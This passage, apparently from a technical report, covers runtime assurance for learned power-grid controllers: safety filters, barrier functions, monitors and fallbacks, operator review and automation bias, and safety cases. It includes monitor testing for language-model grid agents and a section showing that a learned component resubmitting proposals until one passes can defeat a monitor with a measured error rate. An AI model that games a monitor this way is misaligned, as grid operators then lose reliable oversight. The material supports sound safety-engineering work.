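where u₀ is the proposed action and S is the set of safe actions.

Suppose a proposal would put 510 MW on a line that can carry 500 MW. An extra megawatt from generator 1 adds 0.6 MW to the line, one from generator 2 adds 0.3 MW, and one from generator 3 adds nothing. The correction has to remove 10 MW from the line without changing total generation. The smallest such correction lowers generator 1 by 16.7 MW, raises generator 3 by 16.7 MW, and leaves generator 2 unchanged.

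Finding the nearest safe point is quick when the limits are linear. The full AC equations make the safe set curved, and the search can then take about as long as the optimal power flow (OPF) calculation that the neural network was meant to replace.

Some grid actions, such as disconnecting a line, cannot be adjusted by degrees. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield for these actions that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield searches a short list of corrective actions for a safe one that changes the fewest controls. On a 14-bus grid, with episodes capped at 200 steps, a learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 187.6 steps with the shield and 164.3 without it. With the shield, average peak line loading fell from 92% to 89%.

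Malik describes safety under the shield as a runtime invariant, but episodes averaged 187.6 steps, so some still ended early. A controller that chose actions at random behind the shield averaged only 102.1 steps. An action can pass a one-step check and still lead to a state where every available action is unsafe. Simplex avoids this by requiring that the fallback can recover from the next state.

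### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach a limit. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side, and require that

dh/dt ≥ −a h(x)

for some positive constant a. If this always holds, h can never fall faster than an exponential decay towards zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

Suppose frequency may fall no more than 0.07 Hz below nominal. Then h is the deviation from nominal, which is negative when frequency is low, plus 0.07 Hz. If a is 2 per second, frequency may fall at up to 0.10 Hz per second when it is 0.02 Hz low, at up to 0.02 Hz per second when it is 0.06 Hz low, and not at all when it is at the limit.

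A safety filter makes the smallest change to the controller's action that satisfies this condition. For a system that follows dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, it solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −a h(x)

If frequency is 0.06 Hz low and falling at 0.05 Hz per second, the filter has to slow the fall by 0.03 Hz per second. On a grid where an extra 100 MW slows the fall by 0.01 Hz per second, the filter adds 300 MW. If the controller's action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

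*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents a version that runs separately at each inverter, the device that connects a solar farm or battery to the grid, and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. It was tested in a simulation of a modified 39-bus grid, based on New England's, with five conventional generators and five inverter sites, where 525 MW of load was suddenly added. The baseline was ordinary primary control, in which each inverter raises its power in proportion to the frequency drop.

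| Test | Did frequency at the inverters stay within ±0.07 Hz? |
|---|---|
| Primary control alone | No, it fell too low at several sites |
| With the filters | Yes |
| With the filters, seven inverter sites and three generators | Yes |
| With the filters and a cap on inverter power | No, it fell too low at one site |

In the capped test, inverters at two sites could not supply all the power their filters requested. A filter cannot enforce a limit without enough reserve power. The filters also had to respond quickly. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese found no violations with time constants up to about 0.012 seconds, but slower filters let frequency fall below the limit. Violations began at smaller time constants in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used to design the filters, so a utility relying on the simplified model could choose too slow a filter.

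The controllers in this experiment were conventional, but the same filter could be applied to a learned controller's actions because the filter's calculation does not depend on how the controller chose them.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, extended the method to voltages. Their filter also covers cases where no available action satisfies every condition. It adds a slack ξⱼ to each condition j and minimises

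‖u − u₀‖² + κ Σⱼ ξⱼ²

where κ sets the penalty for breaking a condition. The filter then always returns an answer, but that answer may allow a violation. An operator should therefore receive an alarm whenever the slack is above zero. In their version of the 39-bus grid, two generator buses were outside the permitted voltage band before any disturbance, so they supervised voltage only at seven buses where the limits were feasible.

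These frequency filters act within fractions of a second, while the set-point network acts every five minutes. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, a barrier filter that acts more slowly than the frequency filters. It would adjust the commands of automatic generation control, which corrects generators' targets between dispatches, to keep lines within their limits.

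### Controllers that satisfy a Lyapunov condition

Developers can also build stability into a learned controller. A Lyapunov function V(x) behaves like stored energy: it is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If

dV/dt < 0

everywhere except at the desired state, the system loses this "energy" until it settles there.

In a simplified grid with a single frequency, let ω be the deviation from nominal and u(ω) the power that the controller removes in response. Then

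M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

where M is the grid's inertia and D its natural damping. Taking V = ½Mω² gives

dV/dt = −Dω² − ω u(ω)

This is negative whenever u has the same sign as ω, meaning the controller removes power when frequency is high and adds it when frequency is low. Developers can choose a neural network structure whose output is zero at ω = 0 and always rises with ω. Training can then change how strongly the controller responds but cannot make it unstable. Albustami and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning frequency controller that is stable by construction and performed well on the 39-bus grid.

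Damare and colleagues verified their fallback, a droop controller that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power, rather than the learned neural controller. They found a Lyapunov function for the droop controller and expanded the region they could prove safe with it. In three microgrid layouts, the droop controller took an average of 102 to 116 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to its target, while the unverified neural controller took 68 to 81. Simplex let them use the faster controller with the verified one as a backup, and the switching rule never intervened in these runs.

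A controller can keep the grid stable and still let it go outside its limits. After a large power plant fails, frequency may drop below the limit before it settles at an acceptable value. Bus voltages are harder to keep within limits because, in detailed grid models, they follow from the power-flow equations at each instant and have no rate-of-change equation. Albustami and colleagues note that standard Lyapunov methods therefore cannot address them directly.

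### Checking the set-point network's proposals

For the set-point network, the simplest safeguard is to calculate the effect of each proposal before sending it to the generators. The monitor would run these checks:

| Check | Reject the proposal if |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Any load, measurement or grid layout is outside the permitted range |
| Power flow on the intact grid | The calculation finds no solution, or any voltage, line flow or generator output is outside its limits |
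| Power flow after each of the 240 single losses | Any case has no solution or breaks a limit that applies after a loss |
| Movement from the present set-points | A generator cannot reach its target in five minutes |

If any check fails, the conventional solver calculates new set-points, which must pass the same checks. An ordinary OPF solution can also break the N-1 rule, so the fallback needs either a solver that accounts for the 240 losses or a procedure for correcting the ordinary solution.

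A grid can exceed a limit while moving from one safe set of set-points to another. Suppose two generators feed a line that carries 480 MW and has a limit of 495 MW. One generator's output must rise by 20 MW and the other's must fall by 20 MW, so the final flow is still 480 MW. If the rise takes one minute and the fall takes five, the line carries 496 MW after a minute. The monitor can check a few intermediate points, or the utility can make both generators change output at the same rate.

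*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a smaller version of this check for language-model agents that propose grid actions. The check runs a linear power flow on a 14-bus grid and blocks actions that would overload a line, cut off part of the grid, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too much load. When it had correct data, it blocked all 461 unsafe proposals in 1,000 trials and no safe ones. Rafy points out that the same grid model was used to label proposals as unsafe, so this result confirms only that the software follows its own rule.

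### How much of the speed gain survives

Giraud and colleagues found that their neural network computed set-points for a 118-bus grid 51 times faster than an AC-OPF solver, including the time for one power flow. The N-1 check needs another 240 power flows. If each takes about one fifty-first of the solver's time, running them one after another takes 4.7 times as long as the solver.

For a fair comparison, the solver's answer goes through the same N-1 check. Times in the table are multiples of the solver's time for one calculation, and assume that every proposal passes.

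| How the 240 cases run | Network plus checks | Solver plus checks | Remaining speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.2× |
| On 24 processors | 0.22 | 1.20 | 5.5× |
| On 240 processors | 0.04 | 1.02 | 26× |

Rejected proposals reduce the gain further, because the utility then has to run the network, the solver and two sets of checks. With 240 processors and one proposal in ten rejected, the average speed-up falls from 26 times to about 7 times. If the cases run one after another, the network saves no time once the monitor rejects more than about 17% of its proposals.

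The comparison is more favourable to the learned controller on a large grid where the alternative is an OPF calculation that includes all contingencies. That calculation is much slower than a plain OPF, and checking a finished proposal is easier than searching for one. A quick linear calculation could also screen out most of the harmless outages, leaving fewer to check with the full AC equations.

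The average also hides the slowest cases. A rejected proposal always takes longer than going straight to the solver, and rejections will probably cluster on afternoons when the grid is stressed. A utility with a strict deadline would have to start the solver and the neural network at the same time, which would save no computing but would give an answer sooner whenever the proposal passed. The speed is therefore more valuable in planning studies, which involve thousands of cases, none of them urgent.

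### When the monitor has the wrong data

Everything so far assumes that the monitor knows the state of the grid. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 240 MW, share 450 MW. Each carries 150 MW, and if one fails the other two carry 225 MW each, so the grid complies with the N-1 rule. Now suppose one line is out for repair but the switch record still lists it as in service. The monitor would still approve the set-points, even though the two remaining lines carry 225 MW each and, if one failed, the last would have to carry 450 MW.

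Optimistic line ratings are another ordinary error. Rafy measured the share of unsafe actions that the monitor accepted when its data were wrong:

| Size of the error | Every line rating too high | Random error in each load reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

Load errors had less effect because they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all hid overloads. The exact shares depend on Rafy's invented line ratings and choice of actions, but even a 5% rating error raised the share of missed dangers from zero to one in ten. Rafy did not test outdated switch records.

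As with a proof, the utility can leave a margin for such errors, at the cost of more rejected proposals.

A checker that uses the same wrong data as the controller gives no independent confirmation. The utility can get some independent confirmation by comparing the flows it measures after each change with those the monitor predicted. In the three-line example, the meters would read 225 MW instead of the predicted 150 MW, which would expose the outdated switch record. This comparison would not reveal a wrong line rating, because the flow would still match the prediction. Finding that error takes different evidence, such as the line's temperature or sag.

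Sometimes the available measurements cannot settle the question. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, considered an action that is safe in one possible state of a system and unsafe in another. They proved that any check must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α bounds the risk of accepting an unsafe action in the second state, β is the chance of rejecting this action in the first, and δ measures how well the data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the data cannot distinguish them and the utility tolerates a 1% risk, the check must reject the action at least 99% of the time even when it is safe. The utility can install another meter, choose set-points that are safe in both states or use the fallback.

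### When the fallback is not available or not in time

A train can usually stop when its controller fails, but a grid has to keep supplying power. Keeping the last set-points works only for a few minutes, because demand changes. The conventional solver is a better fallback, but it fails more often when the grid is heavily stressed, which is also when the monitor is likely to reject the learned controller's proposals, so the two failures are not independent. After a severe loss there may be no set-points that satisfy every limit, and operators then have to decide whether to shed load.

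The fallback's response time must include communication delay. Damare and colleagues ran their neural controller on a computer at a different site from the simulator, and each exchange took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control step, so every action arrived one step late. Only about three steps separated the switch from a violation, so a slightly longer delay could have used up most of the margin. The set-point network has five minutes, but the utility still needs a deadline for switching to the solver's answer if no proposal has arrived.

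### Replacing the network without a new safety argument

One attraction of runtime assurance is that developers could retrain or replace the learned component without redoing the safety argument, because that argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. Wan and colleagues worked out when this is valid. ("Generator" in their title means the component that proposes actions.) The monitor has to define a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe ones, the learned component must have no other route to the equipment, and the fallback must be safe whenever it takes over. The probability of a violation over T steps is then at most

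Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the monitor allows for, εₜ is the probability that the check itself goes wrong at step t, and η covers the remaining risk in the safety argument for the fallback. The learned component does not appear in the formula. If the check is a fixed calculation that provably allows for the whole range of possible states, every εₜ is zero.

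The claim fails for a monitor that has only a measured error rate. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and the learned component keeps submitting new proposals until one passes. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k proposals, or 40% after ten and 92% after 50. A replacement can also make different mistakes from its predecessor, including more of the kind that the monitor misses.

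A replacement network may trigger the fallback more often, which matters if the evidence for the fallback assumes that it runs rarely. Suppose the fallback solver fails once in 10,000 calls. If the monitor rejects 1% of the set-point network's 288 daily proposals, the solver will fail about once every nine and a half years on average. If the monitor rejects half of a new network's proposals, the solver will fail about once every 69 days.

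Like a proof, the safety argument covers only the limits that someone specified. If the utility replaced the set-point network, it could reuse the argument for the limits that the monitor calculates, provided that the monitor's data, the grid model and the solver stayed the same. Before approving the new network, the utility would still have to test how often the monitor rejects its outputs and any behaviour that the monitor does not check.

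## Relying on human operators to catch errors

If the monitor approves set-points based on an outdated switch record, a dispatcher who knows that a repair crew has taken a line out can refuse them. This is a good reason to have a person approve what an AI component proposes, and some laws require human oversight. But a utility can count on the reviewer in its safety argument only if it has evidence of how often reviewers catch bad proposals, just as it needs evidence of how often a relay opens when it should.

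### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the AI or its data, the skill to judge the proposal, and the authority to refuse it. An operator who had to approve every proposal from the set-point network would be in this position:

| Requirement | The operator's situation |
|---|---|
| Time | 5.6 seconds for each of the 54 generators, or 2.8 seconds for each of the 108 targets, with no other work |
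| Independent information | The same state estimate that the network and the monitor use, unless the utility adds another source |
| Skill | Experience of choosing set-points, which fades if the network always chooses them |
| Authority | Useful only if the operator can switch to the solver without first proving the proposal wrong |

Giving the operator more time would not help much by itself, because each target in a dangerous proposal can look normal and nobody can work out the 240 power flows of the N-1 check in their head. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid assistant that lets the operator test each suggested action in a load-flow simulation before approving it. This is useful for an occasional switching action, but with the set-point network the operator would only repeat a calculation that the monitor had already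 run.

The utility also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer within five minutes. If the system treats no answer as approval, proposals go through unchecked when the operator is busy with a storm. If it hands control to the solver instead, a missed review costs some money, but no unchecked proposal goes through.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly, or despite evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured it in 56 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify its cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked alone, and 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. For some of the 42, it also recommended actions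 or carried them out. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

Students who received correct advice from a diagnostic aid diagnosed nearly every fault, while those working alone diagnosed 91%. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) accepted it. Only one of the 14 unaided students (7%) got the same fault wrong.

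Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened all the readings needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the proposal.

The aid still improved accuracy on average, and on these figures it would do so as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses were wrong. But the students were a poor safeguard against its errors. A utility might find that its operators have a 7% error rate when working alone and assume that they would miss 7% of the AI's errors. If they behaved like these students, they would miss six times as many.

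With only 42 students, the true rate of accepting the wrong diagnosis could plausibly be from 29% to 58%. Even the lower figure is well above the one failure in ten demands that SIL 1 allows. The earlier relay calculation assumed that operators fail to relieve an overloaded line one time in ten. If they failed 43% of the time, the relay could fail no more than once in 860 demands, instead of once in 200, to meet the same target.

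Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts as well as novices, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may be wrong much less often, which could make each error harder to notice.

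*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 people handled faults at a formaldehyde plant from a simulated control room, some with AI advice and some without. Those with advice reacted faster, followed the procedures more accurately and reported less workload, but they scored lower for situational awareness and overall performance. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The results need some caution because the abstract reports increased awareness, contradicting the paper's own comparison of the groups, and the stated group sizes add up to 48, not 47. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many AI errors people would have caught.

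### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system for failures, which people do badly when failures are very rare. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, an operator can't check them properly in real time.

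Operators' skill at taking over fades without practice. They usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal operation requires but have had less practice.

If the set-point network makes one dangerous proposal in 10,000 runs, operators would receive one about every 35 days. With five crews sharing the shifts, each crew would see about two a year, among some 21,000 good ones. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that grid operators must already remain competent at some high-impact tasks that are so infrequent an operator may never perform them in a career.

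Manzey and colleagues found slight signs of skill loss after students had used an aid for only two hours. When working alone again, those whose aid had carried out the repairs were a little worse at keeping oxygen within limits than they had been at the start, while the others had improved. The aids did not make the students significantly worse at diagnosis, but the study was too short to show the effect of several years of use. A utility could limit skill loss by having each crew regularly run the grid with the conventional solver and practise emergencies on a simulator.

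### The alarm failure of August 2003

The best-known case of grid operators relying on a tool that had silently failed is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which involved no AI and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators' screens showed no sign of the failure, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good order.

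Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm. Neighbouring grid operators and power plants phoned with reports of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't recognise how serious it was. The company's computer staff had restarted a failed server without checking with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators realised at about 3:42 that the alarms were not working, and the uncontrolled cascade began at about 4:06.

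MISO, the regional coordinator, should have been able to see the problem independently. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes, but an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix an error and forgotten to switch them back on. Further data problems kept it from working fully until 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

Psychologists call it an omission error when people fail to act because an automated aid did not prompt them. In an early experiment described in *Automation*, people with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, compared with 83.68% for people without one. But the aid also caused them to miss events that it failed to flag.

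The set-point network could fail silently if it kept repeating proposals based on old data. The utility can guard against this by putting the time of the measurements on every proposal and sending a test alarm every few minutes, so that operators notice when one is missing.

### AI advice for grid operators

eGridGPT, the research system from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, combines human review with simulation. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, describe a generative model that can write code to run the control room's analysis tools and pass results from one tool to the next. A digital twin, which simulates the grid from its network model and real-time measurements, checks the AI's answer. The operator then reviews the recommendation and can adjust it.

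One aim of AI software is to trace large numbers of alarms to a few causes, which would give operators more time to think. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

However, the digital twin takes its data from the live control system, so it is not an independent check. Choi and colleagues also suggest using the twin to generate training data for the model, but the model would then share the twin's errors.

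The European research project AI4REALNET has studied GridOptions, the tool that suggests substation changes to TenneT's operators a day ahead. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. All eight completed 11 tasks, four of them without help. Three then used the tool freely, gave it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and reported almost no workload. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first test. Trust among all eight averaged a moderate 69.2.

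GridOptions shows operators several plans with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Its designers expect this to make operators less likely to rely on the AI too much or too little. The study could not test that because it included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues suggest adding such cases and testing operators under a higher workload. The project now has a broader evaluation plan, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

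Operators can also reject advice too readily. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson et al., 2022) tested a neural network that recommended ways to fix contingency violations in a realistic control room. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, mostly disregarded the tool and did about equally well with and without it. The test revealed faults in the tool's design. It identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and its suggestions often departed from normal operating procedures. One person's results can't show how operators in general would behave.

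### Explanations and confidence displays

If reviewers accept bad advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, better displays should help, but the evidence is mixed. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which greater transparency substantially improved the accuracy of people working with automation. The meta-analysis covered several kinds of transparency, including showing the raw data behind the advice.

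Their own experiment with confidence ratings found no benefit. They asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions, using an aid that gave the right direction in 24 of 32 cases. The students followed about 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. Half of them saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. Those students followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

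The ratings may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right in 59% of the difficult cases and all of the easy ones. A display with accurate probabilities might have worked better.

In an earlier experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance which factors the aid considered. These students followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in a previous study without that explanation. But the researchers had also changed how the aid calculated its advice, so the explanation may not account for the whole improvement.

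Explanations also did not protect people from misleading AI predictions in a large nursing experiment. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from Ohio State University, reports that more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three AI tools on ten patient cases. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Annotating the predictions did not significantly change this.

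A utility cannot tell from trust surveys whether its display works. In the first ship experiment, differences in stated trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often students followed the aid. The utility therefore has to test the display with wrong advice and count how many of the errors operators catch.

### When review adds protection

These experiments mostly measure how people respond to bad advice in short sessions, and do not measure the failures that operators prevent when the software has no useful advice. PJM's staff handled the 2022 windstorm with tools designed for simpler situations, and in 2021 operators in Texas prevented a blackout of the whole state grid by ordering load shedding. Operators can also find information missing from the data. Choi and colleagues give the example of a meter that shows 58 MW on a line whose breakers appear open. Software can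 flag the contradiction, and an operator can phone the substation to find out which reading is wrong.

When reviewing the set-point network, the operator should therefore concentrate on information the monitor lacks. At the start of a shift and after every switching operation, the operator could confirm which lines are out, where crews are working and which generators have temporary restrictions. The operator could also review the proposals the monitor rejects. A 1% rejection rate would mean about three a day, few enough to investigate properly.

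Training has to include the kinds of failure that operators are supposed to catch. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared people who had experienced missed alarms in training with people who had only been told that failures might occur. Among the 24 participants, the experience reduced omission errors but did not make people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The utility should therefore train operators on both silent failures and plausible but wrong set-points.

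A utility can use a simulator to measure how well its operators catch bad proposals from the AI. By the rule of three, a crew would have to catch 30 bad proposals in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. The bad proposals have to be rare and unannounced, because people who expect an error every few minutes will look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. If the crew misses many of them, the utility should give operator review little or no credit in its risk calculation, even if every proposal still needs an operator's approval.

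## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

A regulator needs a reason to believe that the set-point network's test results, proofs, monitor records and operator trials together show that the network is safe enough to use. The utility gives that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea to the 1970s, when engineers began to write down how a system's design and tests showed that it was safe. Since the 1990s, engineers have organised the argument as a tree of claims.

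### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A test of the runtime monitor is enough to show all four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor misses fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000 |
| Evidence | It rejected all 3,000 bad proposals in a test |
| Argument | A monitor that missed one in 1,000 would have had only about a 5% chance of rejecting them all |
| Assumption | The test proposals resemble the bad ones that the network actually makes |

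Reviewers should spend most of their time on the assumption, since few would dispute the evidence or the arithmetic. In a full safety case, this claim would support a larger one, and so on up to the top claim about the whole system. Engineers usually draw this tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation or Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, which makes it easy to spot a claim with no support.

### The six stages of AMLAS

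*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for adapting safety cases to learned components. Developers build the case alongside the component, so they may have to return to the data or even the requirements if a test fails.

| Stage | What the developers do | For the set-point network |
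|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out from the hazard analysis what the component must achieve | Decide how much of the target falls on the network, given that a monitor checks it |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn this into measurable performance and robustness | Limit violations for any loads from 60 to 100% of nominal, including small meter errors |
| 3. Data management | State what the data must contain, then collect three separate sets | Require enough afternoons when every load is high |
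| 4. Model learning | Train the model, test it and record the reasons for each design choice | Explain why the network has three layers of 50 neurons |
| 5. Verification | Test or prove each requirement independently of the developers | Run unseen cases and prove the limits on generator targets |
| 6. Deployment | Connect the component, predict its errors and test the whole system | Test the monitor and fallback, then begin shadow operation |

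For stage 3, developers have to consider whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients. A grid dataset can be unbalanced in the same way if it covers every hour of the day but hardly any storms.

In stage 5, the developers must not see the verification data, because they would tend to fix those particular cases instead of the general problem. Stage 6 requires a log of erroneous behaviour. This lists the wrong inputs and outputs that engineers expect, and they use it to design the system's response to each. Stage 6 applies again in full whenever an update goes into service.

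*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the method produces. That is a lot of documentation for one component, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have to produce most of it by hand.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service, so it suits the set-point network, which learns from solved cases, better than it suits a language-model agent. It also leaves some difficult claims for others to develop, including that the test platform is representative of the real one. For a grid, that claim covers every difference between the simulator and the equipment.

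### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's own framework, is stricter about the reasoning. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are. This usually requires a side claim. For instance, if engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard they listed, they also need evidence for the side claim that the list is complete.

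The framework also requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim, for example because the tests used an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded overload. Engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. They keep the record of defeaters in the safety case, much like a hazard log.

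One way to find undercutting defeaters is to ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. A common measure of the weight of evidence e for claim c is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the set-point network makes 30,000 decisions in spring without a dangerous proposal. A network that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass this test 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 5% of the time. The result therefore has a weight of (0.74 − 0.05)/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 0.87, as evidence that the network has the lower of these two failure rates. It has no weight as evidence that the network is safe on hot afternoons, because a spring test would come out the same whether or not that were true. Asking whether a test would come out differently if the claim were false is useful even without the formula, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally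 prefer ratings of low, medium and high to exact numbers.

They also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

### A safety case for the set-point network

The top claim might be that, within its operating conditions, the set-point system sends dangerous set-points to the generators less than once in 1.2 million runs and breaks the N-1 rule no more often than the solver it replaces. The system consists of the network, monitor, fallback solver and operators together.

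| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The network has control only within its operating conditions | Tests with missing, late and false readings | A false reading that looks normal |
| The network makes a dangerous proposal less than once in 10,000 runs | Replay, shadow operation, and proofs about generator voltage targets | Few hot afternoons and no ice storms in the tests |
| The monitor misses fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000 | Code review, 3,000 deliberately bad proposals, and comparison with a second grid model | Wrong switch records or line ratings |
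| The solver takes over in time, and its answers pass the same checks | Injected failures and timing tests | The solver fails more often when the grid is stressed |
| Operators find and correct wrong switch records | Unannounced errors in simulator sessions | Storms, when records change fastest and operators are busiest |

The argument needs two side claims. The first is that the table covers every way dangerous set-points could reach the generators. The second is that all the evidence describes the versions now in service. This second claim becomes false as soon as someone changes the network or the grid without updating the case.

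The switch record is the weakest point overall, because one wrong entry can defeat the monitor, the solver and the check on operating conditions at once.

### Why the failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the network makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 runs, the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, and operators miss one in ten of what remains. Multiplying gives

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸

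or one harmful proposal in about 950 years, if the protections fail independently.

Now suppose the switch record is wrong in 0.1% of runs, which is just under nine hours a year. During those hours one proposal in 100 is dangerous, the monitor approves it because it relies on the record, and the operators approve it because their screens show the same thing. Wrong records alone then cause 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ harmful proposals per run. That is about one a year, 1,000 times the multiplied figure. In general, for a shared cause S,

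P(all fail) = P(S) × P(all fail | S) + P(no S) × P(all fail | no S)

and the first term can be much larger than the second even when S is rare.

With these figures, the top claim holds only if the switch record is wrong for no more than about 40 minutes a year. If operators phoned the substation after every switching job and caught nine errors in ten, the record could be wrong for about seven hours a year. The operators would then add real protection, as a relay does, because neither would depend on the record.

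*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists shared causes and too little independence among the defeaters for any design with a monitor. Designers can also make a monitor less independent while trying to improve it. For example, if the monitor used a learned forecast to avoid rejecting good proposals, an error in the forecast could cause an error in the check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that a safety layer that uses learned outputs can no longer be assumed free of faults. The layer keeps its guarantee only if those outputs come from a function independent of the one it supervises.

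The proof that the voltage targets stay within limits rules out one type of failure, whatever the monitor does, but it does not change the chance of an overloaded line.

Confidence in the claims needs a separate calculation. The top claim requires all five sub-claims, so doubts about them accumulate. If the utility is 95% confident in each and they are independent, its confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are not independent, it can rely only on

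confidence in all n ≥ (sum of the n confidences) − (n − 1)

which gives 75%. With 20 claims instead of five, the two figures fall to 36% and zero.

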